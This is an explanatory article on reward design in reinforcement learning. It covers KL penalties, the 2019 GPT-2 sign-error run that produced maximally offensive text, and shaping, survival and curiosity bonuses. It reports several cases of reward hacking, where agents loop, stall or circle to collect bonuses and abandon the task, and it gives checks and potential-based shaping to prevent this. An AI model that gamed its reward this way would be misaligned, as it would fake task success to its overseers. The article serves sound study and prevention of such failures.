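# Reward terms that do not judge quality: KL penalties, shaping, length and format bonuses in AI training

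## Sorting the parts of a training reward: which ones judge the output

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, to make its answers more accurate, useful or suited to a product. The reward is usually a sum of several parts. One part measures how good an answer is. Others keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, reward progress toward an answer, discourage long answers, or enforce a layout that other software can read.

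We call the first part the evaluative reward and each of the others a non-evaluative term, because they change what the model learns without judging quality. The training algorithm receives only the total, which doesn't show which part judged the output. A coding mistake at OpenAI in 2019 happened to separate the effects of the two kinds of reward.

### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Hired raters read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the happiest. From several thousand such choices the team fitted a reward model, a second network that gives a continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). The reward for training GPT-2 combined that score with a charge:

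R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a positive weight. This term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. It grows when the model produces text that training has made much more likely, and averaged over many outputs, it keeps the model close to its starting point.

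Then a code change introduced a bug that reversed some signs, and a training run finished while the team slept. Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and that flipping the reward's sign alone would usually have produced incoherent text. Their account makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole of R and the second applied to the penalty inside it.

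| Signs | Quantity to maximise | Text it favours |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | r − β log(π/ρ) | Happy and fluent |
| Whole reward reversed | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Badly rated, with a payment for leaving normal language |
| Whole reward reversed, penalty reversed again | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Badly rated and fluent |

The last row matches what happened. The penalty was reversed twice, which left it unchanged, while the score was reversed once. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, Writer's script for a video about the incident, describes a single flipped minus sign. Flipping the sign of r alone would also produce the last row, but it would not explain why the team expected a reversed reward to produce incoherence.

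OpenAI told raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was cheerful. The reward model gave such text its lowest scores, and the reversal made them the highest. Soon the language model wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the work, describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Nobody noticed until training had finished. The team suggested a stop cord like the one on Toyota's assembly lines, which would have let any rater halt the training.

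In this run, where the score was reversed, the KL penalty kept the sentences natural, as it would have done for happy text, because its formula contains two probabilities and no information about tone. Ziegler and colleagues also show that with the score the right way round and no penalty, the model writes strings such as "easily easily easily". The penalty therefore produced the fluency, whatever goal the score set, so fluent output and a steady KL reading are no evidence that the goal is right. The penalty arguably made the outcome worse in this run, since gibberish would have been useless to anybody.

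### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of judge

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the idea with a thermostat. The situation, or state, is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. A rollout is one complete episode of such decisions. For a language model, this is usually one prompt and one full response, which gets a single score at the end. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward under a given reward function.

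The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Lambert notes that training on human preferences usually sets γ to 1, so that every token of a response counts as part of one action. Discounting matters more when an agent takes many separate actions in a changing environment.

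The evaluative reward comes either from a reward model, as in the GPT-2 work, or from an automatic checker. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that a learned judge teaches taste, while a program such as a unit test teaches judgement. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes both common kinds of checker. The mathematics checker takes the last boxed expression in the response, normalizes its notation, and compares it with a reference answer. The code checker runs the submission against 20 randomly chosen tests, each limited to 4 seconds and 300 MB of memory, and gives the reward only if the submission passes all of them.

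An evaluative reward can be inaccurate. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired raters on 38% of the four-way sentiment comparisons, where blind guessing would give 25%. On a summarisation task, the raters preferred the output of models that copied whole sentences from the source to summaries that people had written, apparently because copying is quick to check. The resulting score was still an evaluative reward because it was meant to judge quality, even though it did so poorly.

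Training algorithms seldom use the raw reward directly. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for reasoning models, samples a group of G rollouts on the same prompt and computes for each one

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

This is the group-relative advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of four answers are correct and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. For the same reason, an added term cancels if every rollout in the group receives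 the same amount. But when the judge has scored all the rollouts the same, even a tiny term that only some receive can determine the direction of the update.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence itself is an average of the log ratio from the GPT-2 formula:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π

The symbol π_ref stands for the reference policy, the fixed earlier model that Ziegler and colleagues wrote as ρ. If a response has probability 0.02 under the trained policy and 0.005 under the reference, the log ratio is log 4, about 1.39, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.14. A response that training has made half as likely has a log ratio of about −0.69, which adds about 0.07 to its reward. The penalty can be positive or negative for a single response, but its average over the trained policy's own outputs is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies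 assign the same probabilities.

### A typical composite reward

With these pieces, a typical reward for a language model looks like this:

R = Q(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + L(length of y) + F(layout of y) + B(rollout)

Q is the quality score from a reward model or a checker. L rewards or penalizes length, F does the same for format, and B is any further bonus, such as for exploration or apparent progress. Averaged over rollouts, the second term becomes −β × D_KL. GRPO implementations often put the KL penalty next to the advantage in the training objective rather than in the reward, and some teams drop it. Mistral's team dropped it because the policy moved far from the reference anyway and a second copy of the model takes computing power. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) gives correctness, length and formatting separate weights, which makes the trade-off between them explicit.

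The weight of these terms relative to correctness varies a great deal. In the Magistral reward, a response without the required layout gets 0 and no further grading. The right layout earns 0.1, a correct answer adds 0.9, and responses close to the maximum length lose up to 0.1. A response gets another 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. *MAGE* (2026) trains language agents on games and other tasks with a much larger reward for success. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) trains on mathematics and gives a large reward for presentation.

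| Reward | Correctness or success | Length | Layout or valid moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 0.9 | 0 to −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 for one language |
| *MAGE* | +10, 0 or −10 | 0 to −1 | −0.5 for an invalid action | none |
| *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* | −0.5 to 4.0 | none | up to 2.5 | up to 1.0 for visible steps |

In the last of these rewards, a correct answer without tags or step markers earns 4.1 out of a possible 7.5. An answer that is off by less than 10% gets partial credit of 1.5 but can reach 5.0 with perfect presentation, so it can outscore that correct answer. The designers may have wanted this, since they state legible reasoning as a second aim, but we can't tell from the total alone whether they did.

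### A test for each term

We can sort most terms by asking whether someone who saw only the output, and was asked only how good it is, could have produced the term's value. This imagined judge also knows the prompt, may be an expert and may consult an answer key, but does not know which model wrote the output, what the model tried along the way, or what the engineers need to run the training.

A checker's verdict passes. So does the score from a reward model, because the raters whose choices trained it did exactly this job.

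The KL charge fails, and the formula makes the reason plain. If two models in training write the same sentence, the sentence is equally good in both cases, yet the charges differ whenever the models gave it different probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that one can fold the penalty into the reward, but the combined reward then carries the model's own parameters inside it and shifts as the model learns. Splitting the logarithm shows how much of the charge a reader could supply:

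−β log(π/π_ref) = β log π_ref(y|x) − β log π(y|x)

The first piece is a fixed function of the text. It is high for text that is likely under the reference model and low for garbled strings, so a reader could approximate it by rating how typical the language is. The second piece rewards text that the current model rarely writes, which a reader could not work out from a single text. Averaged over outputs, it is an entropy bonus, which rewards variety.

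Shaping terms, which give the model hints along the way, depend on the path it takes. In MAGE, an agent that wins a game after making an illegal move receives less reward than one that wins without one. An exploration bonus depends on what the policy has done before, which can't be seen in the output. *IRIS* (2026), on mathematics in English, Hindi and Marathi, adds a reward for similarity between the model's working and an already verified solution. A judge would not mark down a sound proof for taking another route, and the paper presents this reward only as a way to stabilise early training.

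Length and format terms are harder to classify because they measure visible features of the output, but those measurements do not show how good the text is. Magistral's length penalty starts when a response nears the hard cutoff on generation, which is a limit of the training system. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th token, because short, complete sentences made the raters' work easier. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a response earns 0.5 for staying within 1,000 characters and another 0.5 for following the prescribed markup, whether or not the answer is right. The length bonus was included because overly long answers were likely to be wrong, but length predicts quality only roughly, and a wrong answer of 900 characters still earns the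 full length bonus.

Some training algorithms separate the reward terms that judge the output from those that don't. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), the quality score determines whether a response becomes more or less likely, and length affects only the size of that change.

### When brevity, layout or fluency is part of the task

The same test can give a different result for a different product. Kuaishou's GameMind Lab, in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), trained game characters with a reward that contains no general quality score. The reward is 1 if a reply follows the markup rules, has between 1 and 100 characters of speech and does not closely repeat the character's earlier lines, and 0 otherwise. The team had found that long replies tire players, that the game cannot display an action whose markup is wrong, and that copied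 lines sound unnatural. A player asked to rate the reply would object to the same faults, so these rules do judge the output, though they are crude and ignore most of what makes a line good.

A format failure can also take away part of an answer's value. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) considers responses that contain the correct answer in a malformed layout. Treating these as either fully correct or incorrect would be wrong, so the reward subtracts a penalty smaller than 1 and stays positive. *R3S* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, describes its checks for layout, language and repetition as "quality constraints". The reward is 1 for a correct answer that meets all of them, 0.1 for an incorrect answer that does, and 0 for everything else. The phrase seems fair for language. Mistral's team also found mixed English, Chinese and Russian in early outputs and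 judged it coherent but undesirable for users. Whether the phrase is fair for layout depends on whether anyone downstream reads the layout or only the checker does.

A length term may also be meant to correct for a flaw in the judge. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a bonus for staying near the length of a reference text, about 97 tokens on average. Without the bonus, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 67.0 on the project's benchmark and wrote 149 tokens on average. With it, the model scored 48.6 and averaged 97 tokens. The paper treats the higher score as verbosity hacking, meaning that extra words raise the judge's score without improving the instructions. If that is right, the length term corrects an error in the evaluative reward. Someone who trusted the judge would instead conclude that the term lowered quality by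 18 points. The scores alone are not enough to decide between these explanations, but a comparison by readers who do not share the judge's weakness could be.

The KL penalty on a particular response does not measure how good that response is, but the penalty is arguably part of the task because it affects the quality of the model's outputs as a whole. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximising a score alone drives a model towards the single best-scoring text, even when the score captures human preferences perfectly, whereas the penalty keeps a spread of outputs around the reference model. That variety may be worth having, and judging outputs one at a time would miss it.

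Ziegler and colleagues used their KL penalty for three purposes. It acted as an entropy bonus, and it kept the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were valid. On the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the raters judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Raters could have been asked to judge coherence too, so the penalty was a substitute for a judgement that nobody had collected. It was a loose substitute because it measured closeness to the original model, and would have allowed any dull or false sentence that model was likely to write.

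For the summaries in the same paper, raters were told to prefer a text that "makes sense on its own". The score therefore already included coherence, and the team claimed only the first two purposes for the penalty, though the formula was the same in both tasks. Whether a term is "non-evaluative" thus depends on its role in a given set-up, which in turn depends on what the judge was asked to assess and on who will use the output.

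## Testing step, survival and exploration bonuses for unwanted best strategies

An agent that earns reward only at the end of a long task may never reach the end by chance, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add heuristic bonuses, which are extra rewards for apparent progress or desired conduct, set by rule of thumb. The agent maximises the total reward, so a bonus can make some other behaviour worth more than finishing the task. That behaviour is then the optimal policy, and a better training algorithm will only find it sooner.

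### The bicycle and the ball

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and losing none on the rest. They wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

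Klassen illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each earlier move toward the goal adds 3. A move forward followed by a move back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this pair indefinitely and eventually earn more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

The other classic case is a soccer-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball, since a team without the ball can't score. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate so that it touched the ball repeatedly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits the example to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). The 1999 paper traced such failures to bonuses that reward entering a good state without penalizing leaving it, and proposed potential-based shaping, which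 adds the missing penalty.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, recreated the bicycle problem on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, and the goal was in the bottom right. Every step right or down earned a bonus of 1, with γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the goal collects a little over 30 in discounted bonuses, plus the goal's reward, while stepping right and left forever collects about 50. Over 100 episodes, the agent reached the goal at first, then got worse at the task as it discovered the loop. It is a useful warning sign when the success rate falls while the total reward rises.

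An agent can exploit a progress bonus that penalizes undoing progress in some places but not in others. *OVRL-V2* (2023), a paper on agents that must find the place shown in a picture, describes a reward from earlier work with two progress terms. The first rewards getting closer to the goal and equally penalizes getting further away, so walking out and back nets zero. The second rewards turning to face the goal and penalizes turning away, but only within a set radius of the goal. The agent could therefore turn away outside the radius without penalty, then go back inside and be rewarded again for turning to face the goal. The trained agent went in and out of the radius repeatedly.

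Learned rewards can have the same fault, even when they are meant to judge quality. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward models. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must climb a ladder to get a key. The reward model rewarded reaching the top rung because real reward usually follows. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent could return to the top rung repeatedly, so it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

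### When a loop beats the goal

Take an agent one step from a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.9. It earns b for each step towards the goal and nothing for stepping away. Entering the goal pays 10 + b and ends the episode. Otherwise the agent can step away, step back, and do this forever. The bonus then arrives on the second step, the fourth, the sixth and so on, which adds up to

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

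Looping is worth more than entering when b is above about 2.68, because 4.74b then exceeds 10 + b. At b = 3, looping is worth 14.2 and entering is worth 13.

A single lap gives the same threshold. Going round once before entering earns 0.9b and delays the 10 + b by two steps, which reduces its value by 19%. The agent ends the lap where it started, so if one lap is worth taking, another is too. With a bonus even slightly over the threshold, the agent therefore never arrives.

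The threshold depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.99, a lap reduces the goal's value by only about 2%, and looping becomes the better strategy when b reaches about 0.2. With no discounting and a limit on the number of steps, delay does not reduce the goal's value, so any positive b makes it best to loop until the last moment and then enter the goal. An engineer who raises γ to make an agent more far-sighted should therefore recheck every repeatable bonus.

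An agent can learn a bad policy even when bonuses haven't changed which policy is optimal. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) trained a simulated soccer striker with small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far out. The baseline agent learned to stand on the ball and scored 1.7 goals on average. A second agent had to reach a minimum average reward, which it couldn't do with the small rewards alone, and it scored 74. It also earned more total reward, so scoring was still the better policy, and the baseline agent had settled on an easier but inferior one. A calculation like the one above would not have revealed a problem with these bonuses.

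*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) reports that agents stopped playing the game and skated on the wall, which may or may not have been their best strategy. The player carrying the ball received a reward of up to 0.003 for skating high on the wall, while scoring gave a reward of 2 per point. If the full bonus arrives at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, skating forever is worth 0.3, too little to justify giving up a point that is a few steps away. At γ = 0.999 it is worth 3, and skating may well be optimal.

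### Survival bonuses and step costs

A survival bonus adds c to the reward for every step the episode continues. Designers use one when failure ends the episode, for example when a walking robot falls over. In the example above, with c in place of b, waiting outside the goal forever gives a return of c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, so the agent stalls once c exceeds 1. At γ = 0.99, it stalls once c exceeds 0.1.

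Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present the bicycle example with this kind of bonus, given for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the rider's best strategy may be to keep circling and collecting the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm describe a different reward, but the reasoning holds. The risk makes the problem worse because a fall ends all future survival bonuses.

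Stalling can also happen when nobody has added a survival bonus on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a competition to make a simulated skeleton walk at a required speed. The original reward had a very low penalty for not moving, and one team's agents stood still. The team multiplied the penalty by 8, with a cap of 12, so that standing still scored slightly below zero while walking at the right speed still scored 10. It then added penalties for unbent knees, crossed legs and a turned pelvis. It avoided positive bonuses because in trials the agent had optimised for those instead of walking.

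In some tasks, the goal is to survive as long as possible. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Harutyunyan and colleagues rewarded the agent for moving the cart in the direction the pole leaned. This repeatable bonus did much less harm than the one on their grid, since an agent that keeps collecting it also keeps the pole up. But it still changed which policy was best. The agent gets no bonus while the pole is perfectly upright, so it earns more by letting the pole wobble.

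A cost per step removes the incentive to stall but can create an incentive to quit. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and is ten steps away, γ is 0.9, each step costs c, and the agent can end the episode at once for nothing. Walking to the goal is worth

0.9⁹ × 10 − c(1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.87 − 6.51c

Quitting gives the higher return once the step penalty c exceeds about 0.59. For an agent one step from the goal, continuing is still better at a penalty of almost 10. A penalty that looks safe in short episodes can therefore make agents that start far from the goal give up. They don't need a formal option to quit, because a crash or a fall that ends the episode works just as well. The grid worlds in Klassen's slides use a penalty of 1 per step without this problem, because their episodes end only at the goal.

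### Milestones

A one-time milestone bonus rewards the agent the first time it does something useful, such as picking up a key. The agent can't earn the bonus repeatedly if the program records that it was given. Without that record, an agent that can drop the key can pick it up again for another bonus.

Even with a record, a milestone can lead the agent to take a longer route. Suppose the agent is again one step from the goal worth 10, with γ = 0.9, and a milestone worth m is one step in the other direction. Going straight to the goal earns 10. Fetching the milestone first earns m now and the goal two steps later, for a total of m + 8.1, so the detour is better when m is above 1.9. The agent still reaches the goal, so this failure is much milder than the loop. If every route to the goal passes through the milestone, as when a key opens the only door, there is no detour to take. The bonus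 can still favour a route that reaches the key sooner and the goal later.

### Curiosity and entropy bonuses

Curiosity bonuses reward novelty. One common version trains a network to predict what the agent will observe next and rewards the agent in proportion to the network's error. The bonus fades as the network learns, unless the next observation is random. A screen showing static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get the most reward by standing in front of it.

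Random Network Distillation (RND) avoids part of this problem. It passes each observation through a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the output. The exploration bonus is the second network's error. The target depends only on the present observation, so the second network doesn't have to predict a random future. An endless supply of new images could still keep the error high.

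Even without such a distraction, the size of the bonus matters greatly. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested RND on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. On a 5 × 5 grid, agents succeeded in 100% of the last 100 episodes with a bonus weight of 0.01, 14.8% with a weight of 0.1 and 4.5% with 0.5. Agents with no bonus had already reached 99.8%, so even the best weight made almost no difference. On an 8 × 8 grid, where exploration was the main difficulty, no weight produced a success rate above 1%. The RND bonus shrinks as states become familiar, so the task reward should eventually dominate, but 3,000 training episodes were evidently too few.

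Entropy bonuses pay the policy for being random, which keeps it trying different actions. Unlike curiosity, this payment doesn't fade. For a single choice among actions a with rewards r_a, the agent maximises

Σ p_a r_a − α Σ p_a log p_a

where p_a is the probability of action a and α is the weight of the bonus. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives p_a proportional to exp(r_a/α). If the right action is worth 1 and the only wrong one 0, the best policy at α = 0.5 still chooses the wrong one about 12% of the time. At α = 0.1 it almost never does. But if the two differ by only 0.1, it picks the worse one 27% of the time even at α = 0.1. The cost is small for each choice and can add up over a long episode.

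Annealing α, which means lowering it towards zero during training, removes this preference. Only some tasks need this. Wang and colleagues kept an entropy coefficient of 0.1 in their grid worlds, and their agents still solved the small DoorKey grid almost every time.

### A bound on the damage

There is a general limit on what a bonus can cost. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy, without the bonus, and let B(π) be its discounted total of bonuses. If each step pays between 0 and b, then B(π) lies between 0 and b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ). Call the best policy for the true task π* and the best policy for the combined reward π′. Since π′ is best for the combined reward,

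J(π′) + B(π′) ≥ J(π*) + B(π*)

and rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π*) ≤ b/(1 − γ)

The true return lost is at most b/(1 − γ).

In the looping example at b = 3, the bound is 30, but the agent loses 10, the most it could lose. At b = 2.6, the bound is 26 and the actual loss is zero, because entering the goal is still best. The bound rules out endless looping only for b below 1, while the real threshold is 2.68. It is loose because it assumes that the unwanted policy earns the bonus on every step and the wanted policy never earns it. The middle expression uses the bonus each policy actually collects. At b = 3 it gives 14.2 − 3 = 11.2, close to the actual loss of 10.

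The survival bonus shows that no smaller bound holds in general. When c is just above 1, the agent stalls and gives up a goal worth 10, and the bound is just above 10.

For a one-time milestone worth m, the same argument limits the loss to m, regardless of episode length. An entropy bonus over n actions adds at most α log n per step. With seven actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limits the loss to about 19, which is too loose to be useful for a task with a reward of 1 for success. All these limits apply only to optimal policies, so an agent stuck like the soccer striker can lose more.

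### Rewards written by language models

Wang and colleagues studied bonuses designed by a language model. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and had it write a Python function that computed the reward at each step. They then trained agents on that reward with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm, and measured how often the agents completed the actual task. The main experiment covered nine grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks, mostly with ten random seeds each.

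In one set of runs, the model wrote the function once. In another, the team first tested the function by training an agent on it for 500 episodes. If the agent succeeded less than 95% of the time, the model received its own code, the results and a diagnosis, and revised the function, up to three times. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning of reward hacking. If both figures were below 0.1, the model was warned that the bonuses might be too weak.

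| Task | No added reward | Written once | Revised after diagnosis | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Two faults recurred in the functions written once. Some got the interface wrong, for example by mixing up the codes for turning left and moving forward. Others gave small bonuses at every step, which the paper calls reward flooding. One DoorKey function gave 0.02 for each forward step, and the agent walked in circles, earning a high reward with a success rate of about 5%. At the study's γ of 0.99, receiving 0.02 on every step would add up to a discounted total of as much as 2.

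The first version of another DoorKey reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Holding the key forever was worth up to 1, four times as much as opening the door. Agents succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The model then replaced the holding bonus with one for getting further across the grid than before, and success rose to 67%. Larger milestone bonuses and more exploration bonuses raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the continuous exploration bonuses, kept the one-time milestone bonuses, and added a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. With full training, the success rate reached 99%.

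The table overstates the diagnosis's contribution, because the revision prompt also contained a list of mistakes to avoid, including per-step bonuses, and the model that wrote the function only once never saw that list. When the team removed both the list and the diagnosis and returned only the numbers, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring the list alone raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test, three language models received the list and a full description of the interface before writing anything. Revision then raised the average success rate in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. A warning before the first draft may provide most of the benefit, and it takes almost no effort to add.

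The reward-hacking alarm also had false positives. In a small test with three seeds, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, perhaps because it had been prompting changes to rewards that already worked. Running and hopping tasks have no defined success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of around 2,000. This set off the alarm every time, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of its reward. A high reward with low success is a reason to watch what the agent is doing before changing the code.

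### A checklist for a new bonus

An engineer can check most bonuses on paper before training:

1. Look for repeatable gains. Find any sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a positive total of bonuses. If the sequence takes k steps and its discounted bonuses add up to L, repeating it forever is worth L/(1 − γᵏ). Compare that with the return from finishing the task. Conditions that switch a bonus on and off deserve special attention, and so do bonuses per event, such as a payment for each tool call.
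2. Look for gains from delay. Compare finishing now with finishing several steps later, including every bonus collected in between. If the reward contains a cost per step, also compare finishing with the quickest way of ending the episode, starting from the most distant position.
3. Look for gains available without the goal. Set the task reward to zero and work out the most that an agent could still earn. Where that is hard to calculate, train an agent on the bonuses alone and watch what it does. During the real training run, log task success and each bonus separately, because the total can keep rising after the agent has abandoned the task.

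## Writing a shaping term so that the best policy cannot change

Ng, Harada and Russell designed potential-based shaping so that an agent cannot gain by collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task. The engineer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and the agent earns the change in potential. A move from state s to state s′ adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. Moving to a state of higher potential usually pays, and moving back costs roughly as much. The potential can be any fixed function of the state, such as the distance to a goal, the number of finished subgoals or another model's guess. The γ in the formula must be the discount factor that the agent applies to its rewards.

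### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, with finitely many states and actions. In these processes, the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. When γ is below 1, adding F does not change the set of optimal policies. When γ = 1, the same result requires that every policy eventually reach an end state where no further reward is available, and that the potential there be zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must also stay within fixed bounds if a task has infinitely many states, such as the joint angles of a robot.

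To prove it, follow the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. So do the two terms in Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After T steps, only the ends of the sum survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

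As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent does not choose that state, so every policy gains the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This also holds when transitions are random, because the terms cancel on every path and therefore in the average over paths.

We can say the same about single actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Starting the sum at s gives

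Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the actions in a state lose the same Φ(s), so the best one remains the best. Klassen reaches this result from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-values through those of the next state:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here R is the task reward and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

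Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ as its solution.

The shift by −Φ(s) applies equally to every policy. A policy that earns 0.3 less than the best one in the original task also earns 0.3 less in the shaped task, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, add that the argument covers agents that see only part of the state. The cancellation happens on every path regardless of what the agent can see, so the program that computes the potential may use a full map even when the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

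### Repairing the looping agent

The looping agent from the last section is one step from a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.9. We can replace its bonus of 3 per step towards the goal with a potential of −3 times the distance to the goal, which is 0 at the goal, −3 one step away and −6 two steps away.

| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step away from the goal | 0.9 × (−6) − (−3) | −2.4 |
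| Step back | 0.9 × (−3) − (−6) | +3.3 |
| Enter the goal | 0.9 × 0 − (−3) | +3.0 |

One two-step lap earns −2.4 + 0.9 × 3.3 = 0.57. Repeating it forever earns 0.57/(1 − 0.81) = 3. Entering the goal also earns 3 in shaping, plus 10 for the goal. The gap between entering and looping is therefore 13 − 3 = 10, the same as with no added reward.

A single lap here earns 0.57, although the theorem is often summarized as saying that loops earn nothing. In general, a loop of k steps from s back to s earns (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive whenever the potential at s is negative. The lap brings no advantage because it delays later rewards. After two steps of delay, the 3 for entering the goal is worth only 2.43, and this loss of 0.57 cancels what the lap earned. Bahrpeyma makes the same correction, noting that moves around a loop can earn positive rewards but no policy can raise its total by looping.

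This matters when reading training logs, which often report undiscounted totals. An agent that stands still one step from the goal earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 per step. Over a thousand steps, the logged total would be 300, although the discounted total never exceeds 3. In some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's failed runs, episodes that ran out of time logged 2.5 to 2.8 in total reward and those that reached the goal logged about 2.1, even though reaching the goal was still worth more after discounting.

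### Why no other form is safe in every task

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the added term cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no policy that is optimal with the added term is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates this result in full.

An added term can change the best policy if its total differs between routes that start from the same state. Suppose the task reward is 1 higher on the right route than on the left, but the added term gives 2 more in total on the left. The right route is best without the added term, and the left is best with it. For any term that gives more to one route than another, someone can write a task in which it makes the worse route best. A potential-based term avoids this because its total depends only on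 the starting state, which both routes share.

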